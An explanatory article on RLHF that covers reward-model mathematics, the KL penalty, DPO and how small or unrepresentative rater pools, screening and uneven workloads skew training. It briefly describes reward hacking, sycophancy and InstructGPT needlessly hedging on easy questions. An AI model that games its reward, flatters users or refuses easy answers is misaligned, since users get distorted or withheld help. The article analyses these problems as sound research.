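# Reinforcement learning from human feedback when the raters are few or unrepresentative

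## How human ratings become a training objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model to produce outputs that people prefer. People compare the model's outputs, a second network learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards outputs that the second network scores highly. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games. In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to its GPT-3 model to make InstructGPT, and later that year used nearly the same procedure for ChatGPT.

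A rater is a person who compares or scores outputs for training, and the rater pool is everyone whose judgements enter the training data. The target population is the people whose preferences or interests the model should serve. The rater pool can be much smaller than the target population. InstructGPT had 40 raters, while a popular chat model has hundreds of millions of users. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) acknowledged in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that their procedure fitted InstructGPT to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the raters and OpenAI's own researchers, rather than to broader human values.

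RLHF is now one of several stages of training. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) places it after a first round of fine-tuning on example answers and alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program, rather than a rater, checks whether mathematics or code is correct. Some developers also use distillation to train a single student model to match several specialist models. RLHF is now left mostly with tone, tact, helpfulness and other qualities that no program can check. These are the qualities people have the most room to disagree about, so it still matters whose ratings are used, even with the newer methods.

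### From comparisons to scores

The process starts with prompts. Ouyang and colleagues took most of theirs from requests customers had typed into OpenAI's web interface, and raters wrote the rest. The model generates two or more outputs for each prompt, and a rater marks which is better. The method relies on comparisons mainly because they are much easier to make than writing an ideal answer.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of ratings by 1,500 people in 75 countries. The prompt asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the rater preferred that answer. Training uses the prompt, the chosen output and the rejected output, but not the rater's reason. The record would therefore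 be the same whether the rater liked the correct name, the advice to check a source or the greater length. Lambert points out that both outputs may be wrong, and that the chosen one is only better than the other.

To turn such choices into numbers, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every output has a hidden score and that the chance of preferring one output to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

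$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two outputs, $r(x,y)$ is the score of output $y$ for that prompt, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The logistic function $\sigma$ converts the difference between the two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each output a 50% chance of being preferred, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives it a 95% chance. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score for the same prompt.

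The reward model is a network that learns these scores. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that gives a single number. They then adjust its parameters, written $\theta$, to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r_\theta(x_i, y_i^{-})\big)$$

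The reward model $r$ is trained on $N$ comparisons. In comparison $i$, the rater saw prompt $x_i$, chose output $y_i^{+}$ and rejected $y_i^{-}$. Training minimizes the sum $\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r(x_i, y_i^{-})\big)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A comparison adds about 0.13 to this sum if the chosen output scores two points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Training therefore fits the scores to the raters' choices as well as one set of scores can.

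### From scores to behaviour

The last step changes the language model itself, now called the policy, which is the reinforcement learning term for whatever selects actions. Here, an action is a complete output. The policy generates outputs for new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts to train their reward model and another 31,000, without human labels, for this step. Developers can collect new comparisons and repeat the cycle, but between rounds the reward model completely replaces the raters.

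The usual objective is:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\pi$ is the policy, and $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ is the set of probabilities it gives to all possible outputs for prompt $x$. $D$ is the collection of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The first term is therefore the average score of the policy's outputs. The second is the KL penalty, a cost on moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model from which this step began. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

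$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

which is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours outputs that the starting model rarely produced. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty exists because the reward model is imperfect. Without it, language models often drift into nonsensical text that nonetheless scores well, an extreme case of reward hacking, which means gaining score without a matching gain in what the score stands for. But the penalty only slows this movement. The objective has an exact solution, in which each output's probability is proportional to

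$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_\theta(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Suppose the starting model produces two outputs equally often, and their scores differ by half a point. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy produces the higher-scoring output about 1.6 times as often as the other. With $\beta = 0.1$, it does so about 148 times as often. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) concludes that errors that look minor in the reward model can become large in the policy. A slight preference in a small pool's ratings can therefore lead the trained model to produce the preferred kind of output almost every time.

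Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the exact solution above to rewrite scores as ratios of probabilities, then fits the policy directly to the comparisons. This simplifies training considerably but relies on the same Bradley–Terry assumption and the same data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore treats DPO as having the same problem of whose preferences the training reflects.

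### Where the rater disappears

The reward model's loss uses an index $i$ to identify each comparison but has no index for the person who made it. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, identifies this as the point where raters with different habits merge into one average rater who may match no actual individual. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the omission to researchers' usual framing of the problem as aligning a system with a single human.

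The standard loss does not distinguish disagreement among raters from indecision in one rater. Suppose ten raters compare outputs A and B, and seven choose A. If nothing else constrains the scores, the loss is lowest when $\sigma$ of the score difference equals 0.7, which puts A about 0.85 points ahead. If one undecided person makes the same comparison ten times and chooses A seven times, the loss has the same terms and gives the same result, even though the ten raters may be two camps with settled and opposite views. The Bradley–Terry model treats a choice of the lower-scoring output as random noise, which fits the undecided person, but the standard loss applies this assumption to both cases. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers also take a majority vote on each comparison before training, which discards even the seven-to-three split.

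Raters often disagree. In three early RLHF projects cited by Casper and colleagues, raters agreed with one another, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness and some from real differences in preference, and the pooled comparisons don't distinguish the two. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that when raters differ, pairwise comparisons alone cannot reveal the underlying mix of preferences. Recovering that mix requires rankings of at least three outputs.

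When a dataset records who rated what, as PRISM does, researchers can measure part of what pooling discards. Raj fitted a separate scale and starting point for each of 1,394 PRISM raters and predicted their remaining scores with 8.6% less error than a single pooled fit. Knowing who gave a score therefore helps predict it. The result is weaker evidence that the pooled ordering is wrong, because the correction adjusts for how generously each person uses the 0 to 100 scale and leaves the reward model's ranking of any two outputs essentially unchanged.

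### The rated objective and the wider objective

The rated objective is whatever the reward model scores highly after training on the pool's judgements, so anyone with the model can compute it. The wider objective, which is what would serve the target population, is harder to define. Liu and colleagues ask whether it should be an average over everyone, a separate target for each group or person, or some compromise that protects against the worst case, a question that no amount of data can settle.

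Some of the gap between the two would exist whoever the raters were, because any reward model makes mistakes when it extends its scores from rated outputs to unrated ones and from the training prompts to new ones. Halpern and colleagues add a third extension, from the sampled raters to a wider population. Four things can go wrong in that third extension or in the ratings themselves, and they need different remedies.

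A small group of raters can misrepresent a population even when it is drawn at random. Suppose half of a population dislikes sarcasm in an assistant, and a developer draws 40 raters from it at random. In about 95 draws out of 100, the share of raters who dislike sarcasm will fall between 35% and 65%. With 4,000 raters, the range narrows to between 48% and 52%. Asking each of the 40 for a thousand more comparisons measures those 40 people's preferences more precisely but does not reduce the sampling error, so a large number of comparisons can make a dataset seem more representative than it is.

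If recruitment favours one kind of person, recruiting more raters the same way makes the results more precise but no less biased. Casper and colleagues see a clear selection effect in OpenAI's practice of choosing raters who agreed with its researchers. They class the difficulty of finding representative raters as tractable, meaning that better methods could address it within RLHF.

Some rating errors would remain even if the entire target population did the rating, unlike errors peculiar to the people recruited, which come from an unrepresentative pool. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking model-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that a rater may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. A reward model trained on such choices gives confident answers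 higher scores, and adding raters with the same weakness reinforces the pattern.

In practice, it can be hard to tell unreliable ratings from real disagreement. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings do not express a preference at all. People answer questions on which they have no view, respond to wording, and interpret words differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If the inconsistency were only random noise, one would expect few majorities to flip, so the result suggests that the unreliable answers lean in a particular direction. However, removing raters also changes who is in the pool, so the figure alone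 cannot show how much of the change came from dropping bad answers and how much from dropping a group of people with different opinions.

Pooling ratings into a single score can misstate what would serve people, even when the pool is large, representative and free of error. Casper and colleagues give an example about one rater's choices that also applies to a population. Output A is worth 1 to everyone. Output B is worth 10 for 40% of people and nothing for the rest. A gets the higher score because it wins 60% of comparisons, although B is worth more on average (4 against 1). The comparisons record which output each person prefers but not how strongly. In an idealised setting with unlimited data, the scores rank outputs exactly as the Borda count does, a voting rule based on the share of pairwise contests each option wins.

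Strictly speaking, only the first two of these harms come from a narrow pool. Shared errors and pooling losses would affect any RLHF system with human raters, although a narrow pool can make them harder to notice because nobody in it is in a position to object.

### What the raters are for

So far, a pool has counted as unrepresentative when it differs from the target population, which assumes that raters are hired to stand in for that population. They can also be hired for other reasons. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles. On the extension model, raters apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. On the evidence model, they help the designers learn either a plain fact or what a community believes. On the authority model, they have standing to decide how the system should behave because they represent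 the people it affects.

One of Coyne's cases is whether it is offensive for a model to reproduce a popular song's offensive lyrics. Suppose 100 raters judge such an output, 65 call it offensive, and the designers think it is fine.

If the raters' job is to apply the designers' judgement, the 65 are wrong, and even a large majority gives the designers no reason to change their minds. The designers should have recruited people likely to answer as they would, perhaps by testing applicants on examples the designers had labelled. They should ask raters something like which output best fits company policy. On this view, disagreement is noise, a majority vote is a reasonable way to remove it, and the designers should drop raters who deviate too often.

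The same answers can also be treated as evidence of community standards. The developer then needs either a cross-section of the community or people unusually good at judging what it thinks, and should ask them whether most people would find the output offensive. Training should keep the 65 to 35 split as a percentage rather than reduce it to a yes, because the split is what the developer is trying to measure. Coyne warns against using agreement between raters as a quality check here, since a divided community ought to produce divided answers. If the question is one of fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, expertise matters more than likeness to the public, and agreement among raters is a good sign.

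Under the authority model, the 65 have decided the matter, and the designers have reason to comply even if they remain unpersuaded. Raters would be asked whether the system should be able to produce the output at all. How to settle disagreement becomes a question of fairness. Majority rule is the usual default, though a minority that loses every time may have a claim to extra weight. Coyne sets demanding conditions for this authority. The pool must be a random or representative selection, and the developer must have agreed to be bound by it. Hiring many contractors who passed a company's screening test does not in itself meet either condition.

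Coyne recommends the evidence model for offensiveness, with the community's standards as the target. He leans towards extension for an assistant's tone, which the company has a fair claim to decide, and towards authority for political controversies. A single pool of raters with a single set of instructions cannot do all three jobs well. If the instructions tell raters only to check that outputs are helpful, truthful and harmless, one rater may apply company policy, another their own convictions, and a third the views of their neighbours. The loss function then combines their ratings as if they had all answered the same question.

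Under the extension model, raters are there to reproduce the designers' judgement, so a pool that resembles the designers is not defective. This point is missing from much criticism of RLHF. Coyne calls worries about such a pool's representativeness "simply misplaced". One would expect the pool to share the designers' background. A pool would be defective if it mirrored the general public and kept giving the public's answers. Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT largely in these terms, so the fact that its raters were not a cross-section of humanity does not by itself show that the project failed at what it attempted.

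Coyne grants that the extension model risks elitism and paternalism, because it leaves decisions that affect very many people to a few designers. This is a fair objection, and recruiting different raters would not answer it, because it concerns who sets the aim. A developer also cannot keep the extension model's control while claiming the public's endorsement, because raters selected for agreeing with the designers lack the independence that would make their endorsement worth having.

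The two requirements coincide when designers, on reflection, want a model that the community would not find offensive. Their raters then extend the designers' judgement only if they judge offensiveness as the community would, so a pool chosen to resemble the company's staff will fail to meet the goal the staff set.

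## Who the raters are and how they are chosen

A rater pool results from several rounds of selection, most of which developers carry out to control cost or quality. InstructGPT is still the best-documented case, because OpenAI published its screening criteria, extracts from its instructions to raters and a survey of the people it hired.

### Vendors and languages

OpenAI hired its 40 or so raters through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, which supplies workers to label data. It had used both, along with a third supplier, Lionbridge, for an earlier project on summarising Reddit posts, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). Anthropic collected its 2022 ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness mainly from US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, according to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis,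 2025), a survey of what five companies have published about training their models.

These channels reach only people who look for paid work online. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2023 World Bank report that puts online gig work at between 4.4% and 12.5% of the global labour force. A rater on Outlier, another such platform, told Nieman Lab that most of her projects paid $17 to $20 an hour. That is a good wage in some countries and a poor one in others, so pay further limits who applies.

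Collecting data mostly in English excludes more people from rating. An automatic classifier labeled about 96% of InstructGPT's data as English, and Ouyang and colleagues thought the true figure might be 99% or higher. They generally told raters to skip items that needed expertise they lacked, but raters sometimes used a translation service to judge simple requests in languages they did not speak. Raters can use a translation to check whether an answer is correct, but it is a much poorer guide to whether a native speaker would find the answer stiff or rude.

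### The screening test

Applicants to be InstructGPT raters took a four-part test. They flagged sensitive material in prompts and outputs that the researchers had already labelled. They ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own. They wrote answers to sensitive prompts, and the researchers marked these answers out of seven. Finally, they listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech.

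OpenAI's researchers used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on the flagging and ranking tasks and a score of six out of seven on the writing task, then made the final choice subjectively. The last question, about which groups applicants felt confident judging offensive content for, was a substitute for choosing raters by background, which OpenAI could not legally do. But a person can feel confident about what offends a group without belonging to it.

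A cutoff on agreement can greatly change the makeup of a rater pool. Suppose half the applicants agree with the researchers on 80% of items and the other half on 70%, perhaps because they see political jokes differently. On a test of 100 items with a strict 75% cutoff, about 91% of the first half would pass, against 16% of the second, so the first half would make up about 85% of the resulting pool. OpenAI's actual cutoffs were looser. Some low scores must have come from carelessness, which a developer has good reason to screen out, but the test could not separate careless applicants from those with a different view.

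OpenAI had adopted this approach after an earlier project in which raters and researchers had different ideas of quality, and the trained model produced summaries that the raters liked but the researchers thought were fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained every rater to agree with them, giving regular feedback and monitoring agreement throughout. Their goal was summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and they hired raters because they had too little time to make all the comparisons themselves. This fits Coyne's extension model almost exactly. By the end, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so further training could hardly have brought the two groups closer.

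Wanting raters to agree with OpenAI's researchers seems reasonable for summaries of Reddit posts. InstructGPT's prompts were far more varied and sometimes touched on controversial subjects, where agreeing with the researchers partly means sharing their opinions.

It is less clear how much the test added to the vendors' own selection. OpenAI also hired held-out raters from the same vendors without screening them, and these raters agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened raters. The screened raters were therefore no more uniform than the unscreened ones, though their judgments may still have been closer to the researchers', which is what the test selected for.

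Other developers screened differently. According to Chalkidis, Anthropic started from Mechanical Turk workers with the site's "master" qualification and kept the most prolific. It did not filter them by agreement, hoping that a looser process would bring in more varied judgements. For its Llama 2 model, Meta tested applicants' reading and writing and checked whether they applied its quality criteria and its guidelines on sensitive topics as intended. Chalkidis could not establish whether the people who compared outputs took these tests, or only those who wrote example answers.

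### Instructions

Instructions can change which answer a rater chooses. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness while collecting InstructGPT's training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same person could follow the instructions both times and choose the answer that complied with a request for dangerous advice in the first phase and the one that refused in the second.

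The instructions given to raters also affected the model. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to reward "epistemic humility", meaning honestly admitting uncertainty, and suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT hedged on easy questions. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result. A more varied pool of raters would probably not have fixed this, because they would all have followed the same instruction.

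When the written rules didn't cover a case, researchers answered raters' questions in a shared chat room. In 2022, Anthropic by contrast mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. That approach gives raters' own views more influence, so the choice of raters matters more.

Contractors further removed from the developer may get instructions without much explanation. A woman who rated outputs for Google's Gemini through the contractor GlobalLogic told The Guardian that her task was to choose the output that best fitted the guidelines, and that the guidelines changed too quickly for anyone to enforce them consistently (quoted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*). Ratings collected while the guidelines are changing reflect several versions of the rules, and the reward model learns a blend of them.

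### Removed ratings and uneven workloads

Developers can narrow the pool of raters again after rating starts. They can also discard comparisons that show little or no preference. OpenAI dropped ties, and Anthropic dropped comparisons in which the rater expressed only the weakest available preference. A reward model trained on the rest has fewer examples of pairs of outputs that people thought were about equally good.

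Removing raters raises the same difficulty of telling carelessness from disagreement. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 research papers published between 2018 and 2025. Researchers discarded or checked work after collection in 72% of crowdsourced tasks on subjective or social topics, such as hate speech and humour, and in 62.5% of other crowdsourced tasks. Many of these checks only catch inattention, but researchers filter more often on the subjects where honest disagreement is most likely.

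The raters who stay do not all have the same influence. To save money, OpenAI assigned most of InstructGPT's comparisons to only one rater each. A rater ranked four to nine outputs for a prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs, so one ranking could produce up to 36 comparisons. The standard loss gives every comparison the same weight, regardless of how many came from the same rater.

If rater $j$ supplies a share $w_j$ of the comparisons, a common measure of how many raters a pool effectively contains is

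$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j w_j^2}.$$

If 40 raters do equal amounts of work, the effective number of raters is 40. If eight of them do 80% of the work in equal parts and the other 32 share the rest equally, the effective number is about 12, which means that preferences estimated from this pool would vary by chance about as much as those estimated from 12 equally busy people.

Anthropic's practice of keeping the most prolific workers tends to concentrate the comparisons among a few people. According to Chalkidis, the early pools usually had 30 to 40 people, and Anthropic published about 160,000 comparisons. If 40 people had made all of them, they would have averaged 4,000 each, and the most prolific would have made many more.

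### Who was left in 2022

OpenAI sent its InstructGPT raters a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. Of these, 22% were Filipino (four people), 22% Bangladeshi (four) and 17% American (three). Seven other countries had one person each. Fourteen of the 19 were under 35, and nobody was 65 or older. Seventeen had a university degree. The numbers of men and women were nearly equal.

These figures describe fewer than half of the raters, and those who responded may not be typical. They are also rough. About 53% of respondents chose "Southeast Asian" as their ethnicity, although only four people were Filipino and no other Southeast Asian nationality appears. The published results include no South Asian category, so many of the others who chose "Southeast Asian" were probably Bangladeshi or Indian.

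According to Chalkidis, Anthropic's 2022 raters all lived in the United States, 68% were white, roughly 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had degrees. Both companies' raters were mostly young and educated but lived in largely different places, so a finding about one company's raters may not hold for another's.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the people to whom they had aligned the model included the raters, themselves and OpenAI's customers. They added that doing the work for pay partly shaped the raters' choices. The customers were not typical users of language models, because for most of the project OpenAI admitted them from a waitlist that had started with its own employees. A customer's interests could also conflict with the public's, for example if a company wanted a model that kept people on its platform as long as possible. The researchers did not claim that any of these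 groups was "the right source of preferences".

### What developers have disclosed since

Chalkidis put ten questions to each developer's public documents, including how the company hired its raters and how many comparisons it collected, and graded each answer from 0 to 4. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gave detailed answers for early models but few or none for later ones. OpenAI's documents for GPT-4 and its successors contained nothing further on hiring. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic wrote only that outside platforms engaged and managed its data workers. Google said it considered age, gender and ethnic diversity in "certain" data projects but did not specify whether these included preference ratings. Alibaba disclosed nothing about who rated outputs for its Qwen models.

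Commercial secrecy is one likely reason. Chalkidis also suggests that companies now write mainly about reasoning and other new abilities, that their rating methods may have changed too little to be worth describing, and that AI ratings have replaced some human ones. Outsiders who argue about the demographics of commercial raters still have to rely heavily on surveys from 2022.

Academic researchers report more than they used to, though from a very low base. Kunilovskaya and colleagues compared two periods:

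| Characteristic of the people doing the work | Tasks reporting it, 2018–2021 | Tasks reporting it, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Nationality or country of origin | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Education | 22.2% | 47.0% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The rise in reporting of education is partly an effect of the coding rules, which counted any task done by experts as having reported it. The study covers language research in general rather than RLHF alone, and it drew its papers from searches for terms such as "human evaluation", which may make reporting rates look higher than they are across the field. Political orientation was reported in only 15 of the 2,667 tasks, although it is an obvious thing to ask people who are judging answers about politics.

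### Raters in 2026

Developers now want more specialists. The same study found that in research, crowdsourcing fell from 47% of tasks to 25% between the two periods, while tasks done by people with high expertise rose from 19% to 37%. In industry, beSpacific's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT* describes a project run by the staffing company Handshake AI, which had employed 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers from various occupations at $50 an hour or more. The freelancers invented realistic tasks from their own line of work, which shapes what a model practises on but is different from rating its outputs.

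Expert raters suit questions of fact, as Coyne's evidence model implies, but on matters of taste, such as how warm an assistant should sound, highly paid professionals may be even less like the target population than the freelancers of 2022 were.

Companies also still use ordinary preference rating on a large scale. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, published by the news site 404 Media in September, that OpenAI had hundreds of contractors rating replies to real ChatGPT conversations. A rater reads the conversation, summarises what the user seems to want, then scores and criticises several possible replies. Some tasks include a short profile of the user drawn from earlier chats. Under the instructions, replies should be accurate, clear and "appropriately warm". Raters also work on making ChatGPT less sycophantic and less inclined to present itself as human. Anthropic told 404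 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

ChatGPT had more than 900 million users, so hundreds of raters is at most about one per million users. That is still many more raters than InstructGPT had. If they are recruited through similar vendors and selected with similar tests, the larger number makes the results depend less on which individuals happen to be chosen, but it does not make the pool more like the public. Raters also have to guess what the user wanted, a problem Ouyang and colleagues recognised in 2022, and a profile of the user only partly helps.

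Nobody outside the companies can say what share of the training signal still comes from human preferences. Chalkidis found that the documents for GPT-5 and Claude 4 did not explain whether or how the developers used human ratings. Meta wrote that "most of our training data is model-generated" for Llama 3, but that does not rule out human judgement, because in RLHF a model writes nearly all the outputs that people compare. The 404 Media report shows that OpenAI still pays for such judgements, but not how much weight they carry relative to program-checked rewards and ratings from AI judges.

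### Raters who use AI

Some ratings collected as human feedback are produced by AI. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes contractors on OpenAI projects who lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One of them admitted it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Another contractor said that colleagues used AI "all the time". Mercor, which hired two of the people Cox interviewed, confirmed that it removes anyone it catches. A few anonymous interviews cannot show how common the practice is, but some of OpenAI's projects have more than 10,000 contractors, so even a low rate would involve many people.

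Cox does not discuss how this affects the rater pool. Suppose people are evenly divided between outputs A and B, and a popular chatbot favours A. If a quarter of raters copy the chatbot's choice, A wins 62.5% of comparisons instead of 50%. That makes A's reward about half a point higher than B's, which can be enough for the trained policy to produce A almost every time if the KL penalty is weak. The raters who used the chatbot may come from ten different countries, but on that comparison they all report the preference of a single model, which a different pool of raters helped to train.

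Checks based on agreement would make this worse, because people who copy the same chatbot agree with one another very often and so look like reliable raters. OpenAI's projects rely instead on human reviewers, who look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. Most of these signs appear in written comments, so reviewers have little to inspect when a rater only clicks on the better of two outputs. Reviewers are not allowed to use AI detectors, Grammarly or AI translation. This rule protects the data but presumably makes the job harder for people whose English is weak, which further selects for fluent English speakers.

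A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output. Random choices pull every comparison towards an even split, which makes real preferences harder to detect. Deliberately bad choices push the scores in the wrong direction.

### Users as a second pool

Users also influence training, and they select themselves. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's customers wrote about 80% of the prompts used to train the reward model, so they largely decided which questions the raters saw. Chalkidis takes the published figures to mean that customers also supplied preferences, and wonders how OpenAI collected them without training anyone. But Ouyang and colleagues describe customers only as a source of prompts, and say that the hired raters ranked the outputs.

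Developers have also used preferences from users of other websites. Anthropic first trained its 2022 reward models on comparisons drawn from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, using community votes to indicate which text people preferred. Meta began training the Llama 2 reward models on public datasets, including Stack Exchange data. Such data can include millions of comparisons, but they all come from people who joined a particular site and cared enough to vote.

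Chatbot users can also rate replies with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI used these votes as an extra reward signal in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. Users have an advantage over hired raters because they know what their requests meant, but most never press either button. Suppose 80% of replies satisfy the user, and that one in 100 satisfied users votes, compared with three in 100 dissatisfied users. Out of 10,000 replies, the developer receives 80 votes in favour and 60 against. The approval rate is therefore 57% instead of 80%, and collecting ten times as many votes at the same rates would not change it.

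The error probably varies with the kind of output, which matters because training depends on differences between scores. An answer that annoys people may attract more votes than one that misleads them, since users have no reason to object to a mistake they haven't noticed. Heavy users also have more chances to vote, so they can dominate this pool as prolific workers dominate the hired one. People who gave up on a chatbot have stopped voting, and people who are affected by its outputs but never use it can't vote.

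## What a small number of raters does to the reward model

Forty raters can misrepresent a population's preferences, however many comparisons each of them makes. Extra comparisons from the same rater add less information the more closely that rater's judgements resemble one another.

### More labels from the same people

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a cautious answer to a blunt one. Each label, meaning one recorded judgement, is 1 if the rater chose the cautious answer and 0 otherwise. Label $l$ from rater $j$ can be written as

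$$x_{jl} = \mu + a_j + e_{jl}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average among all the people the developer might have recruited, and $a_j$ is the difference between rater $j$'s average and $\mu$. The term $e_{jl}$ covers everything else that affected that choice, such as the prompt or a lapse of attention. Let $v_B$ be the variance of $a_j$ between raters, and $v_W$ the variance of $e_{jl}$ within one rater's labels.

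If rater $j$ gives $k$ labels, averaging them divides $v_W$ by $k$. It does nothing to $a_j$, which is the same in every label. The rater's average therefore has variance $v_B + v_W/k$. Averaging over $m$ independently recruited raters divides all of that by $m$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{v_B}{m} + \frac{v_W}{mk}.$$

More labels per rater increase $k$, which shrinks only the within-rater part. The between-rater part, $v_B/m$, falls only when the developer hires more people.

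The same result can be stated as a number of independent labels, each from a different person, that would give equal precision. Let $\rho = v_B/(v_B+v_W)$, the correlation between two labels from the same rater. Then

$$n_{\text{labels}} = \frac{mk}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

Dividing the number of labels by the Kish design effect, a measure from survey statistics, gives the equivalent number of independent labels. With 40 raters, 1,000 labels each and a correlation of 0.05 between labels from the same rater, the design effect is 50.95, so the 40,000 labels are about as informative as 785 independent ones.

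Even a correlation of 0.05 means that if the population chooses the cautious answer half the time, individual raters' rates typically differ from that by about 11 percentage points, putting them at 39% or 61%. A developer who treated all 40,000 labels as independent would report a margin of error of half a percentage point, when the real margin is about 3.5 points.

| Raters | Labels each | Total labels | Equivalent independent labels |
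|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 672 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 785 |
| 40 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 798 |
| 80 | 500 | 40,000 | 1,541 |
| 400 | 100 | 40,000 | 6,723 |

Paying the same 40 people for ten times as many labels adds the equivalent of only 13 independent labels. The equivalent total can't exceed $m/\rho$, which is 800 here, however many labels they give. Spreading the original 40,000 labels over 400 people would raise that total far more. It need not cost more per label, although screening and training 400 people would cost more.

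The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that nobody has directly measured how strongly RLHF raters' judgements correlate within groups. At a correlation of 0.01, the 40,000 labels would be worth about 3,640, and at 0.2 only about 199. The correlation must also vary by subject. Raters hardly differ over whether a recipe lists its ingredients, so nearly every label on such questions counts in full. More labels also let a developer cover more prompts, which a reward model needs. A small pool does the most harm on questions of taste and value.

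Raters can also be similar because they share an employer, a region or working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply the same formula to groups of raters. If 1,000 people give one label each but work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, their labels carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. Hiring through more vendors can therefore matter as much as hiring more people. None of these calculations accounts for biased recruitment, because $\mu$ is the average over the people a developer could have recruited, not over the people the model serves.

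### Unequal workloads and linked comparisons

When raters do different amounts of work, the between-rater part of the variance becomes $v_B/n_{\mathrm{eff}}$, where $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the effective number of raters. In the earlier example, where eight of 40 raters did 80% of the work, $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ was about 12, so the 40,000 labels are worth about 245 independent ones instead of 785.

Real workloads can be at least this uneven. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examined three datasets for testing language understanding. In one of them, OpenBookQA, 84 people wrote the questions, but one worker wrote 24% of them and the five busiest wrote more than half. These shares imply that the dataset had at most about 12 effective contributors.

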